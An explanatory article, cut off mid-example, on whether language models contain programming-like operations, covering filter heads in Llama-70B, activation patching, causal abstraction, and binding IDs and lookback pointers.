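# Programming Abstractions Inside Language Models

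## What would count as a programming abstraction inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The procedure it follows is learned in training, which adjusts billions of numerical weights to improve the predictions, and is not written by a person. The finished weights come without function names, variable names or comments. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the procedure after training. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares this task to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code.

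Some researchers have found parts of language models that behave like programming operations, such as filtering a list, following a pointer or calling a function. It is easy to describe a part this way but hard to show that the description is correct. The description may correspond to a real step in the computation, or it may only restate the model's outward behavior. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of the network and some care with programming terms.

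### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Given the prompt "Options: bus, peach, pen. Find the fruit. Answer:", a capable model continues with "peach". The prompt is a shortened version of one in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025).

The first step splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A table then supplies a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, for each token. At this stage the vector for "peach" would be the same in a recipe or a poem. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 80 of them in Llama-70B, the model that Sen Sharma and colleagues mainly studied. A layer never replaces a vector outright. It adds to it:

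```
vector after the layer = vector before + attention output + MLP output
```

This running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) did much to shape this view of the transformer. Every component reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so a component in layer 30 can use what a component in layer 5 wrote, as long as nothing in between has cancelled it.

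Attention heads are the components that move information from earlier positions to the current one. Consider a head at work on the final colon of the prompt, where the model must produce its answer. The head multiplies the residual stream at the colon by a learned matrix to get a query. From every position up to the colon it computes, with two more matrices, a key and a value. The query encodes what to match, the key encodes what each position offers for matching, and the value is what the head copies when they match:

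```
q = h(colon) · W_Q       k_j = h(j) · W_K       v_j = h(j) · W_V
weight_j = softmax over j of ( q · k_j / √d )
output   = ( Σ_j weight_j · v_j ) · W_O
```

Here h(j) is the residual stream at position j, d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the matrix W_O brings the result back to the size of the stream. The softmax function turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose the scaled scores are 1 for "bus", 4 for "peach" and 0 for "pen", and ignore the other tokens. The weights are then 0.047, 0.936 and 0.017, so the vector that the head adds to the stream at the colon comes mostly from the value at "peach". Each layer has many heads, which run in parallel, each with its own matrices.

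An MLP layer moves nothing between positions. It transforms each position's vector separately, with one matrix, a non-linear function and a second matrix. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe a common reading of this as a memory: each neuron in the layer has an input pattern and an output vector, and the better the stream matches the pattern, the more of the output vector the neuron adds. At "peach", an MLP layer might add the information that a peach is a fruit. (The literature calls these patterns and vectors keys and values too. They sit fixed in the weights, whereas an attention head computes its keys and values afresh for every text.)

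After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the colon into one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Every component adds its output to the same stream, so the logit of "peach" is, apart from a rescaling step, a sum of contributions from individual heads and MLP layers. This is a large part of why researchers can hope to analyze the network one component at a time.

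### The programmer's vocabulary

Six operations recur in the research.

| Operation | What it does | Pseudocode |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Applies a function to every item in a list | `map(category, [bus, peach, pen]) → [vehicle, fruit, stationery]` |
| Filter | Keeps the items that pass a predicate, which is a yes-or-no test | `filter(is_fruit, [bus, peach, pen]) → [peach]` |
| Reduce | Combines the items into one result | `reduce(add, [3, 4, 5]) → 12` |
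| Lookup | Retrieves a stored value by its key instead of computing it | `capital["Peru"] → "Lima"` |
| Pointer | Holds the location of some information; dereferencing it fetches the information | `p = location_of(item 2); fetch(p) → peach` |
| Function call | Runs a stored procedure on the arguments supplied | `plural("peach") → "peaches"` |

The fruit prompt combines three of these. Sen Sharma and colleagues analyse such tasks as a map that identifies each item's category, then a filter, then a reduce that puts the result into the required form. "How many fruits are there?" would need the same map and filter but a different reduce.

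These operations are abstractions because the caller can ignore how they work. A programmer who writes `sort(list)` need not know which sorting method runs, and a colleague can swap in a faster one without changing the rest of the program. Many callers can also reuse the same code. Hiding the details and reusing code both depend on agreed interfaces. In compiled programs, calling conventions fix where the caller puts the arguments and where the function puts its result. A tool called a linker relies on these conventions to join modules that different people compiled separately. In *Latent Assembly*, Chen, Zhang and Feng (2026) apply this analogy to language models and ask whether one internal operation leaves its result in a form that another can take as input.

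To implement a filter, the network needs something that acts as the predicate. This must be able to change while the list stays the same, and it must feed the same machinery whether the test is "is this a fruit?" or "is this a vehicle?". A component that raised the probability of "peach" whenever fruit came up would solve the prompt without being a filter.

Even then, the fit can only be loose. Rousell, in *A Low-Level Representation for Transformer Computation*, describes ordinary programs as running one or a few threads of exact steps with discrete control flow, and model algorithms as many components computing approximate values in parallel. In the worked example above, the head returns a blend that is about 94% peach and 5% bus, rather than exactly `[peach]`. A standard transformer also has no `if` statement that skips irrelevant code, because every head and MLP layer runs on every token.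 The number of layers is fixed, so the computation of one token can't include a loop that continues until the job is done. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, add that a model can have several ways of doing the same thing at once, which they call parallel mechanisms.

Rousell also notes that people designed the abstractions of programming, while useful abstractions for networks will have to come mostly from the architecture and from whatever training converges on. (People can also write transformer programs by hand, in languages such as RASP.) A programming name for a trained component is therefore a hypothesis about what it does, and may describe it only roughly. One of the field's best-known explanations is of the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by raising the probability of "B"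 after "A B … A". Rousell reports that when researchers measured it strictly, the usual two-step description accounted for only 35% of the improvement in prediction that induction heads bring.

### What is computed, and how

Much confusion about such claims comes from mixing up levels of description. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels in 1982, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell et al., 2025) applies them to language models. The computational level concerns which problem a system solves and what the ideal solution is. Marr's example was a cash register. Shoppers expect the total to be the same whatever the order of the items, and this follows from the rules of arithmetic, however the machine works inside. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps used to reach the solution. The implementation level concerns how these are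 physically realised, which in a language model means particular neurons, heads and weights.

For the fruit prompt, the computational description is to return the item that is a fruit. At least two algorithms would do this. A model could test the items once it has read both the list and the question. If the question comes first, it could instead test each item while reading the list and store a yes-or-no flag with that item. Sen Sharma and colleagues found evidence of both algorithms in Llama-70B, and which one dominated depended on whether the question or the list came first. The model's accuracy was 99.32% in either order, so scoring its answers would not have revealed the difference.

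The implementation can also mislead. Chen and colleagues took transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, so the right answers were available. They collected twelve anonymous steps that rearranged a sequence and tried to determine which of the 66 possible pairs performed the same operation. Comparing the transformations gave the correct answer for all 66 pairs, while comparing which attention heads the steps used gave the correct answer for 33, no better than chance. Neither a high score on the task nor a list of active heads is enough to support a claim at the algorithmic level, such as "the model filters the list."

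### Patching

The main tool for identifying the algorithm is patching, which replaces an internal activation (any vector the network computes along the way) with one recorded on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the basic procedure. The researcher picks two similar prompts, runs the model on the first (the source prompt), and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on the second (the destination prompt), overwrites a chosen activation with the saved one, and compares the output with that of the unpatched run. Patching requires access to the model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights.

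Here is a swap for the fruit example:

- Source: "Options: bus, peach, pen. Find the fruit. Answer:"
- Destination: "Options: van, shirt, plum. Find the vehicle. Answer:"

Without intervention, the model answers the destination prompt with "van". The experiment copies the residual stream at the last two tokens, "Answer" and ":", from the source run into the destination run at one layer, then lets the remaining layers run as usual. The prompts are built so that each hypothesis about the copied vectors predicts a different word. If the vectors have no influence, the output stays "van". If they already contain the answer, it becomes "peach", which appears nowhere in the destination text. If they encode a position in the list, it becomes "shirt", the second item in the destination list, because "peach" was second in the source list. If they encode the test "is this a fruit?", it becomes "plum".

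Sen Sharma and colleagues ran swaps of this design on Llama-70B. In the middle layers, roughly 30 to 55, the equivalent of "plum" became the top-scoring candidate, and the swap succeeded about 70% of the time. The score for the equivalent of "shirt" also rose, but less, so the stream carried some information about position too. After about layer 60, the swap just copied the source answer. We would expect this order if the model holds a test first and a result later. In a narrower version, the researchers swapped only the queries of selected attention heads, which they call filter heads.

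Heimersheim and Nanda caution that sufficiency and necessity need separate experiments, and this applies to every result of this kind. Putting a working activation into a failing run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Putting a corrupted activation into a working run tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The two tests can give different answers. If either of two attention heads can do a job alone, corrupting one doesn't break the behaviour, even though each head is sufficient. If the job needs both heads, restoring only one doesn't repair the behaviour, even though each is necessary.

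Another limit is that a patch detects only what differs between the two prompts. The pair above cannot reveal the parts of the model that recognise a question about a list, because both prompts contain such a question. A result also may not hold for kinds of prompt the researchers didn't test.

### Causal abstraction

A single successful swap shows that one vector behaves like one variable. Causal abstraction makes precise the larger claim that a network carries out a whole algorithm. Under this definition, an algorithm describes a network when the two respond in the same way to matching changes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, present causal abstraction as a safeguard against "just-so" stories, explanations that sound right but have no connection to the model's workings.

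*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses the addition of three numbers as an example. Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that a network computes x + y first and then adds z. The researcher picks a place in the network that might hold the intermediate sum, and uses 1, 2, 3 as the destination input and 4, 5, 6 as the source input. In the algorithm, replacing the destination's intermediate sum (3) with the source's (9) gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher makes the same replacement at the chosen place in the network, which is called patching, and checks whether the network also outputs 12. The correct totals for the two inputs are 6 and 15, so the network is unlikely to output 12 by accident. A network that computed y + z first would add equally well in ordinary use but would have no place that passes this test.

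Repeating the comparison over many pairs of inputs gives a score called interchange intervention accuracy:

```
IIA = (swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output) / (all swaps tried)
```

A score of 1 on every possible swap would mean an exact match. Geiger and colleagues show an exact match in a small network that they built by hand to compare pairs of shapes. It has only 81 possible inputs, so a computer can check every combination. Nobody can do that for a language model, so researchers sample swaps and accept an approximate match. The score also depends on which swaps they choose. If the source and destination are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the score is just ordinary accuracy on the task. An intermediate value often lies along a direction that runs across many neurons, so the candidate place need not be a distinct set of neurons. A common method searches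 for a rotation of the vector that aligns this direction with the algorithm's variable.

### Grades of evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that interpretability papers often describe their evidence as if it were of a stronger kind. They use three levels of evidence from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (for this very input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence at one level does not justify claims at the next. If a classifier can tell from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, this shows that the refusal is readable there, but not that the layer computes it. If editing the layer changes how often the model refuses, researchers have learned the effect of that edit under the tested conditions,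 which is not enough to identify *the* refusal mechanism.

Claims about programming abstractions call for somewhat finer distinctions:

1. A researcher can decode the information. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, tells fruits from other items.
2. The behaviour resembles the operation. The model picks the fruit out of many different lists, or the attention of some head falls on it.
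3. Changing the part changes the output as predicted. After the swap, the model answers "plum".
4. The part is portable. The same vector picks out the fruit in a bulleted list, in a Spanish list or in a different kind of question.
5. The model natively uses the part. Its ordinary computation, with no researcher intervening, runs through it.
6. Several tasks share the part.

Decoding is the weakest grade because, as *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* points out, a probe can succeed on a representation that plays no role in what the network does. A probe can also pick up the wrong concept, since a direction that is active on every fruit may track food in general. Beckmann and Queloz therefore distinguish sensitivity (active when the concept is present) from specificity (most active only then), and treat causal effect as a separate test.

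When a model behaves like a program on some inputs but not others, the failures can help show whether it contains the same routine. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment by McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. The accuracy of a counting routine would not depend on how common the answer is, but someone who tested only round numbers would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4 had such a routine.

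The idea of an operation with arguments becomes useful when part of a computation can be moved from one input to another. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues gave a model a small table of people, asked for Alice's job, and saved the internal state after the model had singled out Alice's record. They then put that state into a run that asked for Bob's city from a different table. The model output Alice's city from the second table. The saved state had therefore carried which record to read, as a pointer does, and not the job or the request for a job. This happened in every trial on two of the three models they tested and in 83% of trials on the third.

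None of this yet establishes native use. A model may contain a correct copy of a value that its later layers don't use, and an edit may change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Chen and colleagues illustrate the first problem with two purpose-built transformers that behave identically. The later layers read an intermediate value in the first network and a duplicate stored elsewhere in the second. Editing the original value redirected the output in 64 of 64 cases in the first network and in none of 64 in the second, though a probe could have read the value in both. A trained language model has no known design to check against, so researchers have to test for native use indirectly, for instance by disabling the part and seeing whether ordinary performance drops.

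Sharing across tasks is the property that most resembles reuse in programming. It is independent of portability, because a vector can work wherever a researcher inserts it even if the model uses it for only one narrow job. Rai and colleagues use "universality" for the extent to which similar features and circuits form across different tasks and across different models. But evidence of sharing across tasks is not evidence of sharing across models, since two models could each reuse a filter on many tasks and implement it in unrelated ways.

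## Do models filter lists with a reusable test?

A model that filters must represent its test separately from both the list and the answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues (ICLR 2026) found such a representation in the queries of a few dozen attention heads in Llama-70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

### A test stored in a query

These filter heads matter most at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. There a head's query encodes the predicate, while the keys at earlier positions carry the meanings of the items. A toy version needs only two numbers per vector (the real ones have 128). Let the first number stand for fruit and the second for vehicles:

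```
keys:       van = (0, 3)    shirt = (0.5, 0.5)    plum = (3, 0)

query for "is this a vehicle?" = (0, 2)
  scores    van 6           shirt 1               plum 0
  weights   van 0.991       shirt 0.007           plum 0.002

query for "is this a fruit?" = (2, 0)
  scores    van 0           shirt 1               plum 6
  weights   van 0.002       shirt 0.007           plum 0.991
```

The scores omit the usual division by √d. The weight of "plum" under the fruit query is e⁶ / (e⁰ + e¹ + e⁶) = 403.4 / 407.1 = 0.991. With the same keys, replacing the query (0, 2) with (2, 0) changes which item the head copies from.

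The toy assumes that keys carry meanings. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this assumption in Llama-70B. They gave its filter heads a query taken from another prompt, say one for the test "is this a fruit?". In the same run, they swapped the fruit's key with the key of an item that was neither a fruit nor what the prompt asked for. In the toy, this swap would give "shirt" the key (3, 0) and the weight of 0.991. Llama-70B ranked the unrelated item above everything else in the list in 432 of 552 trials. The experiment covered only single-token items.

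### The query swap and the learned mask

The central experiment repeats the previous section's swap between a fruit prompt and a vehicle prompt, but changes only the queries. The researchers save a filter head's query at the last token of the fruit prompt and patch it into the vehicle prompt. The head's attention then moves from the vehicle to the fruit in that prompt's list. They save the query before the model adds information about token positions to it, which suggests that these heads match on meaning and depend little on an item's position.

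A change in one head's attention doesn't necessarily change the model's answer. The strongest filter head, head 19 in layer 35, raised the logit of the target item by about 3.5 when the researchers patched it alone, and the next strongest by about 1.4. The remaining heads still carried the original test and could outweigh the intervention. The researchers therefore searched for a group of heads to patch together. They gave every attention head in the model a switch, called a mask, and trained the switches on 1,024 examples:

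```
query in the patched run = mask × source query + (1 − mask) × destination query

loss = − logit(target) + average logit of the other items + 0.02 × (sum of all masks)
```

A head with a mask of 1 receives the source query, and a head with a mask of 0 keeps its own. The first two terms of the loss reward masks that make the model choose the target item over the rest of the list. The last term penalises each head with a mask of 1, which keeps the group small. A lower penalty added heads that introduced noise, and a higher one removed heads that were needed. With a penalty of 0.02, the search selected 79 heads, fewer than 2% of the total, mostly in the middle layers. Groups of 79 heads chosen by their attention patterns or individual effects were less effective.

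To score the group, the researchers patch all its queries at once and check whether the target becomes the most probable of the items in the destination list. They call the share of successes "causality". It is a close relative of the interchange intervention accuracy from the previous section, and in spite of its name it is just a success rate:

```
causality = (swaps after which the target item ranks first in the list) / (all swaps tried)
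```

For object types such as fruits and vehicles, the 79 heads scored 0.863 on 512 examples. A random set of 79 heads scored 0.00, because a swap that does nothing leaves the model with its original answer.

Some details of the procedure favour a high score. The researchers used only examples that the unpatched model answered correctly, patched the last two tokens instead of one, and compared the target only with the other items in the list. They also averaged each source query over several versions of the prompt, with the correct item in a different place each time. Without averaging, the swap sometimes carried over the position of the old answer, so the model might pick the second item because that position had been correct in the source prompt. Averaging raised the scores by 7 to 10 points. Patching one token instead of two made little difference and gave a score of 0.819. More fundamentally,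 the search selected heads for making this kind of swap work. The score for objects therefore shows that a small group of queries can redirect the model, but evidence that they encode a general test has to come from cases outside the search.

### Where the test transfers

The researchers reused the 79 heads they had found with object types for other kinds of question. The prefix in the last column is a line before the list, such as "Recall the nationality of these people", that prompts the model to recall the relevant facts.

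| Kind of test | Example | Causality | With a recall prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object type | Find the fruit | 0.863 | – |
| Profession | Who is an actor? | 0.836 | – |
| Country of a landmark | Which is in Peru? | 0.576 | 0.670 |
| Nationality | Who is from China? | 0.504 | 0.625 |
| Rhyme | Which word rhymes with "glue"? | 0.041 | – |

The result for professions is the most persuasive because the search didn't involve people. The results for nationalities and landmarks lie in between, although Llama-70B answers questions about both almost perfectly (99% and 100%). The improvement from the prefix fits the idea that a filter head can only match what the item's vector already contains. If the model hasn't yet added "Chinese" to the vector for Jet Li, the query has nothing to match.

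Tests for rhyme almost never transfer, and the same heads also fail to attend to the right items when the test involves counting letters or alphabetical order. A programmer's `filter` accepts any function that returns yes or no, but a filter head is more like a database search that can only use columns already filled in, and those columns record what things are, not how their names sound. The experiment tested only heads chosen for object types, so it doesn't rule out a filter for rhymes. A search that started from rhyming prompts might find other heads.

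Changing the wording or layout mattered much less than changing the kind of information. A query from a list on a single line worked on a bulleted list. Llama-70B's queries also transferred well between languages. In Gemma-27B, a smaller model from Google, every pairing of English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai scored between 0.76 and 0.85. Causality in Llama-70B was still close to 0.8 with seven wrong items in the list.

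A simpler explanation for all these successes could be that the source query encodes the answer "cherry" instead of the test "is this a fruit?". The swap would then appear to work because "cherry" resembles "plum" on the new list more than it resembles "van". To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues used source prompts that asked for a fruit but whose lists contained none, so the query could not encode a correct answer from the list. The swap still succeeded in 410 of 512 cases (0.80), which is strong evidence that the query mostly carries the category.

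Queries can also be combined. The researchers added the query for "is this a fruit?" to the query for "is this a vehicle?" and patched the sum into a prompt with a third question. The model picked the item that was a fruit or a vehicle in 334 of 512 cases (0.65). The toy example shows why this might work. The sum of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (2, 2), which gives "van" and "plum" a score of 6 each and "shirt" a score of 2.

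They describe the result as a logical "or", which is accurate for their prompts because each list had exactly one item that met either test. But the arithmetic adds up how well an item matches each test. In the toy, an item with the key (3, 3) would score 12, higher than both the van and the plum, whereas a true "or" would treat all three alike. Testing the real heads on a list with such an item would show whether they compute "or" or something closer to the best overall match.

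### Six tasks with one filter

Programmers reuse `filter` because many different tasks start by selecting items from a list. To test whether the model reuses its filter heads, Sen Sharma and colleagues built six tasks that all require a filter but differ in the reduce step that follows. They searched for heads separately on each task, then disabled those heads by making them attend, at the last token, only to a marker at the start of the text, so that they could carry over no information from the list. The table gives accuracy on 512 examples per task, all of which the intact model had answered correctly, so accuracy starts at 100%.

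| Task | Example | Heads found | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select one | Find the fruit | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Select one, multiple choice | Which of these is clothing? (answer: "d") | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Select first | What is the first building? | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Select last | What is the last animal? | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count | How many vehicles are there? | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
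| Check existence | Do you see a kitchen appliance? | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The ablation shows that the model ordinarily uses these heads in the four selection tasks, which a swap cannot show. But the ablation is less specific than the swap because it blocks a head both from matching items and from copying them to the final token. It therefore cannot separate the loss of the test from the loss of the transport. The multiple-choice result suggests that both are involved, since a model that had lost only the test and guessed among six letters would be right about 17% of the time, far more than 0.4%. The argument that the model needs the *test* therefore rests on the two experiments together.

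The selection tasks also share heads. Heads found with one task usually had a causality of at least 0.7 on the others, except for those found with multiple choice. The heads are mostly different from function vector heads, a known type that carries a representation of a task the prompt demonstrates by example. Only seven of the 79 heads belong to both groups.

Several tasks use the same heads, but a query from one task does not always work in another. In a second set of transfers, the researchers moved queries between tasks. For instance, they moved a query from "find the fruit" into "count the vehicles", where success would mean that the model counts the fruits. Queries from "select first" and "select last" worked well within their own tasks but transferred poorly to others. The query for "the first building" apparently mixes the test for buildings with the instruction to take the first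 one. A programmer would separate the two, passing the test to `filter` as a predicate and then taking the first result.

The heads' output is less clear than their input. They could return the selected item itself or its position in the list, which later layers would then use to fetch the item. To find out which, the researchers used two prompts with the same items in a different order and patched the heads' output from the first prompt into the second. This raised the scores of both the item that had been correct in the first prompt and the item in the same position in the second, so the heads seem to output both the item and its position. The researchers call this result somewhat inconclusive, partly because heads in earlier layers might be passing the test to heads in later ones.

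### Counting and checking existence

There is little evidence in the table that Llama-70B counts items or checks whether any exist by filtering a list and then reducing the result. A program would normally do it this way, selecting the vehicles and returning the length of the result, or selecting the kitchen appliances and returning whether any remain. Without the relevant heads, Llama-70B still answers 90% of the counting questions and nearly 99% of the existence questions that it could answer before.

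On the existence task, even the query swap had little effect within the task, so the model presumably gets its answer some other way. Heads found on the selection tasks don't work for counting, but heads found on counting work to some degree for selection. Sen Sharma and colleagues conclude that counting shares part of its circuit with selection and adds other parts that they have not identified. Llama-70B also answers only 67% of the counting prompts correctly, compared with 99% for selecting one item.

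Other research suggests that some models keep a running tally. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) located the directions in which six open-weight models represent a count, and shifted the vectors along those directions at every item position. From the middle layers onward, this changed the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 per item in three models, while random shifts of the same size had little effect. In those three models, the count builds up across the items and only later reaches the final token. The shifts did not affect the answers of the other three, so even open-weight models from the same period may not share a standard method. A simple tally also would not explain how models handle the prompts in the table, where the list comes before the instruction. A model reading "Trombone, Flute, Guitar, Train, Car" has not yet received the instruction to count vehicles, so it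 would have to keep a tally for every category that might come up.

Models do something closer to filtering when they write out their reasoning before giving the count. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) examined Qwen and Gemma models that list the matching items one at a time. As the model writes each entry, a set of retrieval heads attends to the next matching item in the prompt, and an internal counter state tracks progress. Disabling those heads raised the rate of failure on the next item by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 6.7 for random heads from the same layers. It also raised the error rate on the final count by 100 points in both models, though disabling random heads raised that rate considerably too, by 37 and 57 points. A transformer cannot loop within the computation of a single token, but these models loop across the tokens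 they write, selecting one item per pass.

### When the question comes first

All the results for Llama-70B so far come from prompts that put the question after the list. When Sen Sharma and colleagues put the question first in both prompts, the causality of the filter heads fell to nearly zero, but the model picked the right item as often as before.

In a decoder-only transformer, the kind behind most chatbots, each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) uses this constraint to explain why order matters in prompts with a passage, a question and a set of answer options. If the options come before the passage, their vectors cannot reflect anything in it, and the model has to match the options to the evidence in a single step at the end. The vectors of options placed after the passage, including a repeated copy, can already take the evidence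 into account. The order makes essentially no difference to models with an encoder, where tokens can also draw on later ones.

The same constraint means that a model can test list items while reading them only if the question came first. Sen Sharma and colleagues call the mark that it then stores in an item's vectors an "is_match" flag. At the end of the prompt, the model only has to find the flagged item:

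```
question last:   read items → read question → test the items at the final token → answer
question first:  read question → test each item while reading it, store a flag → find the flag → answer
```

One experiment removed the flags by replacing the residual stream at each list item's position with one from a neutral text that contained the same word but no question. A "peach" vector from an unrelated sentence still represents a peach, but it has no flag marking it as the fruit the question asks for. Accuracy fell to 46.09% when the question came before the list but was still 96.06% when it came after, which shows that the patching itself did not break the model.

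The second number is also evidence about the map step, which identifies what each item is. Sen Sharma and colleagues did not investigate this step. They took it from earlier research on factual recall, which describes how models add associations to the vector for a named thing as they process it. Their result fits that account, because when the question comes last, the model can use a vector for "peach" from almost any text. Whatever makes it recognisable as a fruit therefore doesn't depend on the list around it. The filter-head experiments don't show how the model produces that information.

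Another experiment moved the flag to a different item. In one example, the question "Which one is the fruit?" came before the list "Watch, Peach, Truck, Monkey, Knife". The researchers replaced the vectors for "Monkey" with those from a prompt that asked for an animal, where "Monkey" would have the flag. They replaced the vectors for every other item with those from a prompt in which that item was a wrong answer, so "Peach" lost its flag. They also patched the last two tokens at one layer with states from a prompt that asked for the vehicle. If the model applied a test at the end, it should have chosen the peach or the truck. Instead, it consistently chose the monkey when the last-token patch was in the early layers. When the question came after the list, moving the flags had almost no effect.

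This is good evidence that the model's answer depends on something it stored with the items while reading them. The experiment does not show that the stored signal is a single yes-or-no bit, as the word "flag" suggests. It swapped the whole residual stream at each item, in every layer, so the signal could just as well be a graded measure of how well the item fits the question.

Sen Sharma and colleagues compare the two routes to lazy and eager evaluation in programming. An eager program computes a value as soon as it has the inputs, and a lazy one waits until a later step needs the value. The comparison fits the timing well. It also fits a practical difference, since a stored flag is useful only for the question that came before the list, while unflagged items remain available for any later question. In other respects the comparison is loose. Programmers often choose lazy evaluation to avoid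 unnecessary work, for example by stopping at the first match, but an attention head scores every position regardless. A program also normally evaluates an expression in only one of the two ways, whereas Llama-70B seems to use both at once. Queries saved from prompts with the question first still had a causality of 0.398 when the researchers moved them into prompts with the question last, so the filter heads evidently receive part of the test even when the model relies mainly on flags.

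A LessWrong post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, argues that such flags cannot be the main way in which models answer multiple-choice questions. One argument is that the right answer may depend on an option the model has not yet read. If a question asks which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, the model cannot flag the first option as correct before it reads the second. The post also reports an experiment that placed the question either before or after the options. It tested three combinations of a Llama 3 model and a question type, all with at least 90% accuracy in both orders. The lists of attention heads that contributed most directly to the correct answer were nearly identical in the two orders. Since flags are impossible when the options come first, the post infers that models rely mainly on some other mechanism in both cases.

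The two sets of results can be reconciled. A direct contribution is what a head adds to the final answer itself, so the method credits the last heads in the chain. A head that copies the chosen option to the end of the prompt would appear in both lists, whether an earlier flag or a match at the last token guided the choice. The post acknowledges that its method could miss a flag for this reason. Moving the flags changed Llama-70B's answers, and the list of heads does not undermine that result. The post's finding is still evidence against two separate circuits, one for each order. More likely, the two routes select the item differently but share many of the later steps.

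No independent group seems to have repeated the filter-head experiments yet, although Sen Sharma and colleagues have published their code and lists of items. Most of their scores come from a single draw of 512 examples, so small differences between scores mean little. They also note that they used the same few prompt templates throughout, which may have favoured particular strategies in the model. The 79 heads generally attended to the right items on less regular prompts too, including negated tests, odd-one-out puzzles and paragraphs containing a false sentence. However, the evidence for this is individual examples, without the swaps and ablations that support the results on lists.

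## Do models use pointers to find information in the text?

A filter head finds an item by its meaning, but meaning alone doesn't show which things in a text belong together. In a two-sentence story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. To say what is in Carla's cup, a model has to keep "Carla, cup, coffee" apart from "Bob, bottle, beer". A search for drinks would find both beer and coffee, and nothing in the meaning of "coffee" links it to Carla. The link isn't stored in the model's weights either, as the capital of Peru might be, because it exists only in this text. Psychologists call this the binding problem, and the term is now used for language models too.

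### Labels for things that belong together

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models solve the problem with labels, which they call binding IDs. The model adds one label to both members of a pair, and answers a question about Carla by finding the item whose label matches hers:

```
vector at "Carla"  = (what Carla is)  + (label 2, in the form for people)
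vector at "coffee" = (what coffee is) + (label 2, in the form for drinks)
```

Their main test used texts that place two people in different countries, such as Alice in France and Bob in Thailand, and then ask which city one of them lives in. They estimated the difference between label 1 and label 2 by averaging over 500 samples, then used it to swap the labels in LLaMA-30B, an early open-weight model from Meta. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text.

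| Labels swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row is the most informative because the second swap undid the effect of the first. This is expected if the model checks only whether two labels match. If the edits had simply damaged the vectors, two edits should have done more harm than one. Random vectors of the same size changed almost nothing.

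Labels taken from one task often worked in another. On capitals texts with three pairs, accuracy was 0.88 with the task's own labels, 0.80 with labels from a task about fruits, and 0.71 with labels from a task about coloured shapes, but only 0.47 with labels from a task with longer, multi-word attributes. Chance was 0.33. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different method, which they call direct binding.

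Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that a label mostly records order (first, second, third). They gave Llama-2-7B lists of seven boxes and their contents, and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers, one direction tracked the order of the boxes. They call the information along it an ordering ID.

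Moving a vector along this direction changed the answer. In one example, seven boxes held coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, and the model was asked about the box with the coffee. It answered "stone" after one step along the direction, "map" after two and again after three, and "string" after four, skipping the coat. The steps were equal in size, but the stretches of the direction that correspond to positions such as "third" and "fourth" vary in length.

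An ordering ID marks an item's place in the list, such as "second", rather than its token position in the text. When Dai and colleagues put filler words before the list, every later token moved, but the ordering direction hardly changed. The ID also doesn't encode how two things are related, so the model must get a relation like "is in" from somewhere else. The direction still tracked order when the text mentioned the coffee and the box without placing one inside the other.

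### Following one reference through a story

Dai and colleagues studied only the vectors in the question, and did not identify the parts of the model that use them. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the labels from the story to the answer in Llama-3-70B. They describe a recurring pattern, the lookback, in terms that a programmer would recognise:

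- The **source reference** is the label at the original word, such as "second character" at "Carla".
- The **address** is a copy of that label, which the model stores next to information it may need later.
- The **payload** is that information.
- The **pointer** is another copy of the label, which the model carries to the place where it needs the information.
- **Dereferencing** happens when an attention head matches the pointer in its query with the address in a key, and copies the payload.

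Storing addresses beside every fact keeps all of them available for a question that comes later. For the question "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", the proposed computation takes two lookbacks:

```
labels in the story:   Carla = character 2    cup = object 2    coffee = drink 2

binding lookback
  pointer    (character 2, object 2)    from "Carla" and "cup" in the question
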